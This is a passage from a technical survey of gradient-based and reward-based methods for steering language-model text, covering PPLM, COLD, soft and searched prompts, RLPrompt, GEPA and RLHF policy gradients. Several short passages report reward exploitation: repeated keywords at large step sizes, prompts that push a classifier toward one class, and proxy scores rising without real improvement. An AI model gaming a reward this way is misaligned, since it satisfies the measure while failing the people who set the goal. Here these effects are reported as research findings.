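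PPLM never has to differentiate through a sampled token. The word-list score depends directly on the next token's probabilities, which are smooth. The sentiment classifier needs the next token as input, so PPLM feeds GPT-2 a soft token instead. Dathathri and colleagues considered REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax for this step but expected both to converge more slowly. The soft token biases the gradient, but the bias doesn't compound because PPLM samples a real token before continuing.

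### Steering compared with picking the best of ten

The attribute model can also rank finished texts, which requires no derivative. Dathathri and colleagues generated ten texts per prompt, removed the repetitive ones, and kept the three highest-scoring texts when controlling for topic or the single highest-scoring text when controlling for sentiment. They tested selection and steering separately and together. The table gives the share of texts that human annotators judged to have the intended attribute and the annotators' fluency ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

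| Method | On topic | Fluency, topics | Positive | Negative | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 3.7% | 34.8% | 3.54 |
| Selection from ten | 15.8% | 3.68 | 28.1% | 54.8% | 3.65 |
| Steering | 46.9% | 3.39 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 2.79 |
| Steering and selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 3.29 |

Steering did better than selection on attributes that GPT-2 rarely produces on its own. Picking the best of $N$ samples can raise the probability of any kind of text at most $N$-fold. With ten samples and a base rate of 3.7%, even a perfect judge would find a positive text only 31% of the time, and the classifier came close. For topics, a perfect judge keeping three texts out of ten would have got about a third on topic, well below the 46.9% that steering reached.

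For negative text the result was reversed, and steering alone barely helped. GPT-2 already wrote negative text about a third of the time, so selection had plenty of candidates. In another test, GPT-2 produced clickbait headlines 36% of the time; selection raised this to 49%, and steering lowered it to 33%. Each sentiment figure comes from only 45 texts, so small differences could be due to chance.

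Steering made the sentiment texts noticeably less fluent to human readers. This decline did not show up in an automatic measure of fluency, the texts' average perplexity under a separate language model, which was 42.1 without steering and 41.8 with it.

We can estimate PPLM's speed by counting passes through the network. Ordinary sampling takes one forward pass per token. Topic steering takes about seven passes per token: a forward and a backward pass for each of three gradient steps, plus a final forward pass. Sentiment steering takes at least 21. Selecting from ten ordinary samples takes ten, so the comparison is roughly fair for topics, but steering used at least twice as much computation for sentiment. Combining steering with selection takes ten times as much computation as steering alone. For the sentiment task, that is enough to generate about 200 ordinary samples, which would be a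 stronger baseline than the ten in the experiment.

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had fine-tuned with a policy gradient to write positive text. Annotators judged 84% of PPLM's texts positive and 13% of the fine-tuned model's. This is weak evidence against policy gradients, because the annotators judged the texts in pairs, and a mildly positive text may have lost to a strongly positive one. An automatic classifier rated 78% of the fine-tuned model's texts positive.

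PPLM steers text away from an attribute by reversing the gradient. Wallace and colleagues (2019) had found strings of words that cause GPT-2 to write toxic text. With a toxicity classifier as the attribute model, PPLM reduced the share of toxic continuations of these strings from 63.6% to 4.6%.

### Repetition at large step sizes

Most of the topic experiments used a step size of 0.01. Dathathri and colleagues also varied the step size for the prompt "The potato" and the topic of science. At 0.04, GPT-2 still wrote sentences about potato research. At 0.05, it wrote one sentence and then repeated the word "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began within the first sentence.

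The word-list score rewards listed words at every position, so the text with the highest score consists of nothing else. Dathathri and colleagues wanted a listed word to appear at least once. The overuse of listed words is reward exploitation without any training, and it happened within a single text despite the KL penalty and the mixing. They reduced the problem by making smaller updates where a listed word was unlikely to fit, and by stopping the updates after 20 tokens.

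### COLD and MuCoLa: optimizing the whole text

PPLM's gradient covers only the next token, so PPLM cannot adjust an opening to suit a later passage. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) optimizes every position together. It represents a text as a list of soft tokens, each with an adjustable logit for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes the soft tokens as input.

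The energy $E$ is minus a weighted sum of scores for the qualities the text should have. One score measures how well each soft token matches the language model's prediction from the soft tokens before it, which encourages fluency. Another is the probability of a given ending after the soft text. If the ending is "has eight legs", its gradient reaches back to the missing subject and favors words such as "spider". COLD updates the whole soft text $\tilde y$ at once:

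$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y) + \epsilon$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. The noise makes different runs produce different texts, and COLD reduces the noise over 2,000 steps so that the text settles.

When the task was to write a sentence containing given words, COLD used more of the words than NeuroLogic, a search method that works directly on real tokens, but wrote less fluently. COLD included 94.5% of the words and NeuroLogic included 91.0%, while human raters scored their fluency at 2.07 and 2.53 out of 3, respectively. In a second task, the model had to write a sentence linking the beginning and end of a story. COLD scored 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, compared with 2.70 for text written without access to the ending.

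COLD is slow. Qin and colleagues measured 33.6 seconds per one-sentence sample on one GPU. It was still faster than a comparable sampling method without gradients, taking 22.7 seconds rather than 33.5 with models of about 350 million parameters.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) introduces MuCoLa, which also uses Langevin dynamics but applies it to token embeddings instead of vocabulary logits. With the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, it adjusts 1,280 numbers per position instead of 50,257. The paper reports varied outputs that satisfied the constraints better and stayed closer to the language model's distribution. It leaves improving performance on longer sequences to future work.

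### What rounding loses

Both methods have to turn their optimized vectors back into tokens. Each update moves a vector in a direction that raises the score, which need not lead to a real token's embedding. Suppose, for simplicity, that all embeddings have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, so that any two are 1.41 apart. Starting from one token's embedding, the program moves the vector by 0.6 and the score rises. Even if the move was straight towards another token's embedding, the vector is still 0.81 away from that one and only 0.6 from the first. Rounding to the nearest token therefore restores the original text and loses the whole gain.

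A larger move can take the vector far from every token, since most directions in a 1,280-dimensional space don't lead towards any token. The score there is as unreliable as for any other soft token, so the nearest real token may score lower than the one the program started from.

Rounding each position separately can also mix words from different answers. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both good answers, and the soft text gives "New" a weight of 51% and "Los" 49% at the first position, then "York" 48% and "Angeles" 52% at the second. Taking the most likely word at each position produces "New Angeles".

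Qin and colleagues found that picking the top token at each position could make the text less fluent, even when the energy included a fluency score. They instead decoded from left to right. At each position, they took the language model's $k$ most likely tokens given the text already decoded, and picked the one with the highest logit in the soft text. After "New", the list would probably contain "York" but not "Angeles". The list can also exclude tokens that the optimization was meant to introduce, so Qin and colleagues added the required keywords to it in some tasks.

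### Gwern's proposal to drop the policy

The score in these methods could also come from a reward model trained on human ratings. The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed this in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, before COLD or MuCoLa. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he used Ziegler and colleagues' code to train GPT-2 to write folk tunes in a text notation. He collected about 7,400 ratings, but the reward training did not improve the music. In 210 blind comparisons, he preferred the reward-trained model's tunes 93 times.

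He thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, but he also suspected that the method wasted samples and data. Policy-gradient training treats the reward model as a black box even though the model is differentiable, and the policy kept finding nearly identical tunes. He proposed removing the policy and using backpropagation to optimize each sequence for the reward model's score.

The idea came up again in an online discussion among AI researchers in 2020. One participant said people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had occasionally discussed it, but did not think anyone had pursued it. Gwern knew of no example that used human feedback either.

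Removing the policy moves computation from training to generation, which can make generation slow, as with COLD's 2,000 steps per sentence. The quality of the reward model may be an even greater problem. Gwern observed that his own reward model seemed easily fooled by adversarial examples. Following its gradient would search for such examples more directly than policy-gradient training does.

### Value Gradient Flow

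Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came close to Gwern's proposal in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*. They still used a fine-tuned language model to write first drafts, but improved the drafts with the gradient of a reward model trained on human comparisons, without updating the language model's weights.

Value Gradient Flow (VGF) starts with several drafts, five in their experiments, and turns each into a continuous representation $u_i$. This can be the list of its token embeddings or a single vector that a separate decoder network turns into text. In its simplest form, each update is

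$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(u_j,u_i)\,\nabla_{u_j}R(u_j)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $N$ is the number of drafts and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The weight $k$ is close to 1 for similar drafts and close to 0 for dissimilar ones, so each draft follows its own gradient and those of its neighbors. A fuller version adds a term that pushes similar drafts apart. VGF decodes the representations into tokens only after the last update, then keeps the draft with the highest reward. With no updates, it reduces to picking the best of $N$ samples.

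VGF limits the number and size of its steps instead of using a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove that a measure of the squared distance between the initial and final drafts grows at most in proportion to both the number and the size of the steps, with a constant that depends on the reward's steepest slope. This limit applies to the continuous representations. It constrains the decoded text less, because a small change to a vector might alter several words or none.

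The VGF paper also proves that VGF can reach outputs the original model would almost never produce, which selection cannot do. For discrete outputs, the proof assumes that moving a vector always gives a new output, which is false when decoding rounds the vector back to the original token.

A toy problem with two continuous variables illustrates the intended advantage of VGF. The data came from regions of low reward, and the learned reward model contained errors. The best of 20 samples still fell in those regions. A policy trained by differentiating through the reward model learned to choose poor actions because of the model's errors. VGF, with three starting points and five steps, reached regions where the true reward was high. The small number of steps may explain why VGF avoided the errors, but this is a single, simple example.

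For language, Xu and colleagues used the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarize Reddit posts and answer users in a dialogue. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one, and each answer with the one human raters had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. PPO is the policy-gradient method, and DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

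| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reward training | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| PPO | 57.3 | 45.5 |
| Best of $N$ | 58.3 | 49.0 |
| DPO | 61.2 | 51.5 |
| VGF | 68.1 | 59.0 |

VGF beat best-of-$N$ by about ten points on both tasks. GPT-4 judged the text independently of the reward model, so the improvement is probably not just a higher reward score. This is the best evidence among these methods that a reward model's gradient can still improve the text after decoding.

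The comparison with policy gradients is less convincing. On dialogue, PPO did slightly worse than the model it started from, which suggests that this PPO run was a weak baseline. The paper does not report error bars for these results or the number of samples used for best-of-$N$. It also does not specify which continuous representation or decoder the language experiments used, so it is unclear how VGF avoided the rounding losses that affected COLD.

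## Soft prompts and searched prompts

COLD and Value Gradient Flow optimize new vectors for every text and then have to turn them into tokens. A soft prompt is a single set of vectors for a whole task, trained once and placed in front of every input without being rounded to tokens. Researchers have also searched for prompts made of real tokens, using the same tasks and the same frozen models. Prompts are therefore the smallest setting in which continuous and discrete optimization of the same objective can be compared.

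### Prompts as trainable vectors

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, worked with T5, a family of language models. T5 first replaces the input tokens with embeddings. Prompt tuning adds further vectors in front of them, which need not match any token, and trains only these vectors. The training data pair each input $x$ with a correct output $y$, and training raises

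$$\log p(y\mid P,x)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid P,x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $P$ stands for the added vectors. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to $P$, and nothing blocks it. The vectors are parameters, like the model's weights, and not sampled outputs. The tokens of $y$ come from the data, so the program never has to draw one.

Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors for each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched fine-tuning of all the weights with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters per task. With smaller models, they did worse than fine-tuning.

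*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained vectors in every layer instead of only at the input. These are the same key and value vectors that PPLM shifts for one text at a time. On a task of describing restaurants from tables of facts, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters reached a BLEU score of 69.7 with a prefix of about 250,000 trained numbers, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning. Training only ten input vectors gave 62.2. Optimizing the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used an extra network to generate it during training, then discarded the network.

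The restaurant descriptions averaged about 23 words, so the gradient can be computed directly even for a long output, as long as the data supply the text. When the score depends on what the model writes, the objective is an average over generated texts, and training needs the score-function gradient, taken with respect to the soft prompt instead of the policy's weights. The estimate multiplies $\nabla_P \log p(y\mid P,x)$ for a sampled text by that text's reward. Prompt tuning computes the same derivative, but for a text known to be correct. Classification doesn't need this estimate even when the score is expected accuracy, because the expected accuracy on an example is the probability of its correct label, which can be differentiated directly.

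A prompt made of real tokens is hard to optimize for a different reason, even when the target is fixed. Backpropagation gives a gradient for each prompt token's embedding, but a token can't move a small step along that gradient, only be kept or replaced with another token.

### Prompts whose nearest tokens describe another task

A possible shortcut to a text prompt is to train a soft prompt and replace each vector with its nearest token, but Lester and colleagues found that the resulting sequences did not read as text. They did find that the tokens nearest a single vector were similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally".

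Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can be almost anything. They picked a target text unrelated to the task and trained a soft prompt $P$ to do two things at once:

$$\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E\rVert^2}{L}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the task. The second is the squared distance to the target text's embeddings $E$, divided by the text's length $L$. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.01$, and training started from the target text's own embeddings. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. The model was GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. An unconstrained soft prompt of the same length was also trained for each target.

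| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, near unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

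With one prompt, the model classified news topics with 89.2% accuracy, though the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, it rated film reviews about as well as with an unconstrained prompt, though the nearest tokens were a line of computer code. Prompts held close to a true description of the task did no better than those held close to unrelated text, with average relative losses of accuracy of 1.6% and 1.4% respectively.

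Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that each vector rounds to the token with the nearest embedding, so a whole region of vectors rounds to the same token. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. The effect was stronger in larger models, but it largely failed with four-token targets, where the overlap was below 60%.

The search began at the target text, so the experiment shows that good soft prompts exist near any reasonably long text. It doesn't show that ordinary training would end up there. The result is still enough to rule out the shortcut, because the experiment used the same target texts for all five tasks. Rounding therefore makes the prompts for film reviews and news topics nearly identical and removes the information about the task.

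It also undermines the more careful plan of optimizing a soft prompt for both accuracy and the readability of its nearest tokens. A prompt can score well on both while the readable text is unrelated to the task. A method has to measure the loss on the text itself to find text that works.

### Searching with gradients at real tokens

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) did this for masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text. The prompt consists of a few "trigger" tokens between the input and the blank. To classify a film review, the model fills the blank with a word that stands for positive or negative. The search improves one trigger token at a time.

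1. A backward pass computes the slope of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the trigger token's embedding.
2. The program takes the dot product of this slope with every embedding in the vocabulary. This ranks all possible replacements by a linear estimate of their effect.
3. It tries the best 10 or 100 candidates in the prompt, with a forward pass for each on a second batch of examples, and keeps the one that works best.

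The linear estimate is rough, but it only has to produce a shortlist, because the third step measures the real effect.

On SST-2, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with a searched prompt and 85.2% with one that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 96.7%. Some of the gain over the handwritten prompt may come from the program also choosing the words that fill the blank. The best trigger words for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

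The forward passes make AutoPrompt slow. A faster method moves each embedding along its gradient and rounds it to the nearest token after every update, but the rounding erases small moves. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, fixed this with PEZ, which keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step, PEZ rounds the copy to real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the unrounded copy.

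If two embeddings are 1.41 apart and each update moves the vector 0.1 from the first towards the second, rounding after every update returns the vector to its starting point, and the prompt never changes. PEZ adds up the moves in an unrounded copy of the vector. After eight updates the copy has moved 0.8, more than half the distance, so it rounds to the second token. In line with this, Wen and colleagues used learning rates between 0.1 and 0.5 for PEZ and between 1 and 10 for the methods that round after every update.

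PEZ is closely related to the straight-through estimator and has the same weakness, since it relies on the slope of the loss at real tokens. But it avoids the problem Khashabi and colleagues found, because it never measures the loss at a vector between tokens.

### RLPrompt: searching with the reward alone

The third way to search gives up the task model's gradient. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, trained a small policy to write prompts of two or five tokens. The policy was a frozen 82-million-parameter language model with one trainable module inserted. It samples a prompt, the task model runs with that prompt, and the result gives a reward. The learning rule was on-policy soft Q-learning instead of REINFORCE, because it often did better in early tests, but like REINFORCE it needs only sampled prompts and their rewards. (*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022)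 uses PPO, a policy-gradient method proper, to train a model that rewrites prompts for an image generator.)

The rewards were noisy, partly because some inputs are easier than others. Deng and colleagues normalized each reward by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for all the prompts tried on the same input, as GRPO does for texts. Without this, training easily collapsed. In classification, the policy can exploit a reward that is only the probability of the correct label by settling on prompts that push the model towards one class whatever the input. To prevent this, they gave a large extra reward for each example the model classified correctly.

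Searching by reward also works when the score depends on generated text. In one task, GPT-2 had to rewrite negative restaurant reviews as positive ones and the reverse, with no example pairs to learn from. The reward was the sum of two neural network scores, one for preserving the content and one for matching the new style. Both networks are differentiable, but the prompt and the rewritten review are made of sampled tokens, and sampling blocks backpropagation from the scores to the prompt.

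With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the searched prompts, each five tokens long, scored 61.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency. Handwritten prompts scored 53.4, and DiRR, which fine-tunes GPT-2 with reinforcement-learning signals, scored 59.6. Human raters put DiRR slightly ahead, at 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.63 for the searched prompts and 4.49 for the handwritten ones.

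The tokens make no sense to a reader. For example, one prompt for this task was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent prompts, it produced texts such as "I love my life (", and the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Yet the ungrammatical prompts still worked on other models, including from masked models to GPT-2 and vice versa. Prompts from small models often worked at least as well on large ones, while prompts from large models did much worse on small ones. So the search had found something these models have in common other than the meaning of the words.

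### Prompts proposed by language models

Newer methods have a language model write the candidates, which keeps the prompts readable. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had a model criticize the current prompt based on a small batch of data. They call the criticism a "gradient", although the method computes no derivatives. The program then edits the prompt to correct the fault. It keeps several candidate prompts and uses most of its test runs on the promising ones.

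*GEPA* (2025) extends the idea to systems with several prompts and several steps. A language model reads full records of the system's attempts, including its reasoning and the output of any tools it called. The model then diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which the program tests. The method also combines lessons from prompts on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other prompt beats in every respect.

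The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, which had 24,000 rollouts (runs of the system). GEPA improved much faster and finished with a substantially higher score. It also beat MIPROv2, previously the leading prompt optimizer, by 12 percentage points on problems from the 2025 AIME.

Part of the explanation is probably how much information each method gets from a run. GRPO reduces a run to one number, while GEPA uses a written diagnosis that can identify the step that failed. A pathwise gradient would provide that kind of detail too, but GEPA gets it without differentiating anything. The diagnosis can be wrong, but as in AutoPrompt, each suggestion is tested before it is kept, so a bad one wastes only that test. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimator, because GRPO changes weights and GEPA changes prompts. GEPA also needs a language model that can diagnose the failures, which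 the people who built AutoPrompt did not have.

### The gap between soft and discrete prompts

Every token's embedding is also a possible soft vector, so the best soft prompt must fit the training data at least as well as the best token prompt of the same length. Soft prompts also have far more freedom, since ten soft vectors for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 contain 12,800 adjustable numbers, while ten tokens from its vocabulary carry at most 156 bits.

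Wen and colleagues measured the difference with that model. Every prompt in the table has ten positions. The first row gives the accuracy without a prompt, using only the fixed wording that would surround it.

| Prompt | SST-2 | AGNews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 58.3% | not reported |
| Tokens, rounded after every update | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| Tokens, PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
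| Soft | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

PEZ achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement on the first two tasks. Either no sequence of ten tokens does much better, or better ones exist and the searches missed them. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, too many to test them all and find out. On the two review tasks, the different searches ended within a point of each other, which suggests they were near the limit of what ten tokens can do. But they all rely on slopes at real tokens, so they could all fail in the same way.

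RLPrompt's results suggest that poor search explains much of the gap between searched prompts and soft prompts. Deng and colleagues trained on only 16 examples per class and averaged accuracy over seven data sets. AutoPrompt scored 56.7% and RLPrompt 75.8%. Both used real tokens and the same model, so the 19-point difference came from the choice of search. Soft prompts scored 69.2%, which is lower than RLPrompt.

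That reversal is possible because the guarantee for soft prompts covers only the training data. With so few examples, the accuracy of soft prompts on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 10.9 points between runs, compared with 0.8 for RLPrompt. Soft prompts still led on news topics, at 82.6% to 80.2%, and Wen and colleagues also found them ahead on that task with just two or four examples per class. Restricting prompts to tokens seems to reduce accuracy when data are plentiful but sometimes to help when they are scarce.

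Restricting prompts to real tokens can also help when the score being optimized is a proxy for something else. Wen and colleagues searched for eight-position prompts that describe a given picture, using CLIP, a pair of networks that scores how well a text matches an image. They then generated pictures from the prompts with Stable Diffusion and used a different, larger CLIP model to score their similarity to the originals. On photographs and paintings from the web, token prompts scored 0.70 and soft prompts 0.41, and soft prompts were also worse on the other three image collections. Stable Diffusion used the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search, so mismatched embeddings can't explain the difference. Longer token prompts had a milder form of the same problem. Each increase in length improved the CLIP score in the search, but the generated pictures were best at 16 tokens. More freedom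 raised the proxy score without improving the pictures, and optimizing against a reward model carries the same risk.

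## Fine-tuning pretrained models with policy gradients

RLPrompt used sampled rewards to choose a few prompt tokens. Developers use score-function gradients, usually called policy gradients in this setting, to update all the weights of language models that write hundreds or thousands of tokens. The gradient estimates are still noisy, but they became useful once researchers applied them to models that could already write.

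### Translation before reward models

Researchers tried policy gradients early on in machine translation. Translation systems learn by maximum likelihood from human translations, but researchers usually judge them by BLEU score, which has no derivative.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small recurrent networks to write headlines, translate German subtitles into English and caption images. REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when the networks started from random weights. An untrained network has a perplexity of about 10,000, and a trained one about 50. The trained network therefore gives each correct word about 200 times more probability on average, and a correct ten-word headline about 10²³ times more, so an untrained network almost never samples anything worth reinforcing.

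Their method, MIXER, starts with maximum likelihood training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps likelihood training for the rest. The part trained by REINFORCE grows in stages until it covers the whole sentence. The reward is BLEU, except for headlines, where it is ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output.

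They compared MIXER with two other ways of training a model on its own output. One sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but still trains it to predict the next reference word. The other feeds the model a weighted mixture of its most likely words, so that backpropagation can run through the whole sequence. The table gives ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other tasks.

| Training | Headlines | Translation | Captions |
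|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Own words as input | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| Mixture as input | 12.78 | 17.77 | 26.42 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

The relaxation barely improved translation and did worse on the other two tasks. However, it was trained to predict reference words, while MIXER was trained on the test metric, so the two methods differed in objective as well as gradient. The objective mattered, since a headline-generation model scored 9.32 on BLEU when trained on BLEU and 5.80 when trained on ROUGE.

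MIXER was also very sensitive to the schedule for extending REINFORCE, according to *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016). The paper's alternative, which estimates each word's future reward from sampled completions as SeqGAN does, trained faster and more stably.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much larger test. Google trained its model by maximum likelihood until the model stopped improving, then continued with a policy gradient, plus a small amount of likelihood training for stability. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences, and the baseline was the mean reward of 15 translations sampled for the same sentence. GRPO later made this kind of baseline standard for language models.

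BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. Google also had people rate French translations from a combination of eight models on a scale of 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before reward training and 4.44 after, although BLEU had risen by 0.81. The test used only 500 sentences and could have missed a small improvement, but Google left reward training out of its experiments on production data.

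Later results were mixed. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes training with reinforcement learning as unstable, though its system, which also used extra untranslated text, set a record on one Chinese-to-English test. *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 survey, concludes that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on the stronger systems of the time.

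### Whether the reward did the work

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that even the successful runs had learned little from the reward. They trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, which raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72.

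A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, but individual updates are not zero. Suppose the two-token model gives A a probability of 0.9 and every token earns a reward of 1. On average, nine updates out of ten raise A's log-odds slightly, and the tenth lowers them nine times as much. These updates cancel over many samples. However, a translation model rarely samples from the same context more than a few times during training, so most contexts get only the small increases. The most probable token then becomes more probable for reasons unrelated to quality. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. Sharper predictions alone can improve BLEU, much as a lower sampling temperature did for the likelihood-trained models in the text GAN comparisons.

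They also simulated how long a policy gradient takes to make the right token the most probable. The simulation started from a real translation model's probabilities for 30,715 tokens. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had barely changed after a million updates. In the real system, when the model's most probable token was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

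On this account, policy gradients mostly change the ranking among tokens to which the model already gives similar, high probabilities. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued in reply that the model had little left to learn from the reward in the earlier experiments, because these used the same kind of text for pretraining and reward training. They took one model pretrained on subtitles from talks and another pretrained on a different domain, and trained both with rewards on the subtitles. The table gives the BLEU scores.

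| Training | Pretrained on subtitles | Pretrained on another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the model's predictions more than any other method but brought no improvement, while the real reward raised scores by up to 6.7 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute part of the benefit of baselines to negative rewards, which let an update move the model away from a bad translation. Without a baseline, the BLEU reward is never negative, so every sampled translation is reinforced to some degree.

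Minimum risk training did best. It samples several translations of each sentence, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and raises the average reward weighted by those probabilities. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method does not maximise the expected reward, so a biased method beat an unbiased one. However, it used five samples per sentence, while the others used one.

The two papers agree that training should start from a pretrained model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer expect all of their methods to fail from random weights, because an untrained model would never sample a translation with a reward above zero.

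### Learned rewards and the KL optimum

Ziegler and colleagues combined a large pretrained model, a reward learned from human comparisons and a KL penalty. They trained the model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to those of the original in 88% of cases when the goal was positive sentiment, and in 86% when it was vivid description. The comparisons were used to train the reward model, which then scored the two million sampled continuations needed to train the policy. Having people score that many would have cost far more.

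Stiennon and colleagues applied the recipe to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The prompts included requests people had submitted to earlier versions of the model. Labelers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3.

The objective in these systems has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, define the distribution

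$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

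The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model with each text's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.1 and token B a probability of 0.9, and that A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.45 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.9996 with $\beta=0.1$. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta=0.03$ and scaled the reward to have a variance of 1. Under the optimal policy, an extra standard deviation of reward then multiplies a text's probability by about $3\times10^{14}$ relative to other texts. This factor is large enough to offset about three tokens that are no likelier under the reference model than in a random draw from its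 vocabulary.

This optimum does not depend on the gradient estimator, so an unbiased pathwise gradient, if one existed for text, could at best reach it sooner than the score-function gradient does. A biased relaxation might converge to a different point. The optimum also reflects any errors in the reward model, since $r$ is the model's score and not the quality of the text.

In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum. With a small model and a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this estimate only for policies close to the reference model, because finding texts typical of a policy $K$ nats away takes roughly $e^K$ samples. Their sentiment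 model was 10 nats away, which would take about 22,000 samples per prompt. A policy gradient avoids this search because it moves the sampling distribution a little at a time.

The formula also implies that the result depends on the starting model, as the summaries show. When reward training started directly from the pretrained model, the policy copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. When supervised training on human summaries came first, the figures were 6% and 30%. The pretrained model already copied occasionally, and the sentences it copied were accurate, so reward training reinforced copying.

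### How pretraining helps the gradient

*Back to Basics* argues that pretraining removes most of the variance problem. Its first evidence comes from a Llama model with seven billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. After the first token, the model put about 60% of the probability on a single token at each step, and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The model therefore chooses among a small fraction of the possible texts.

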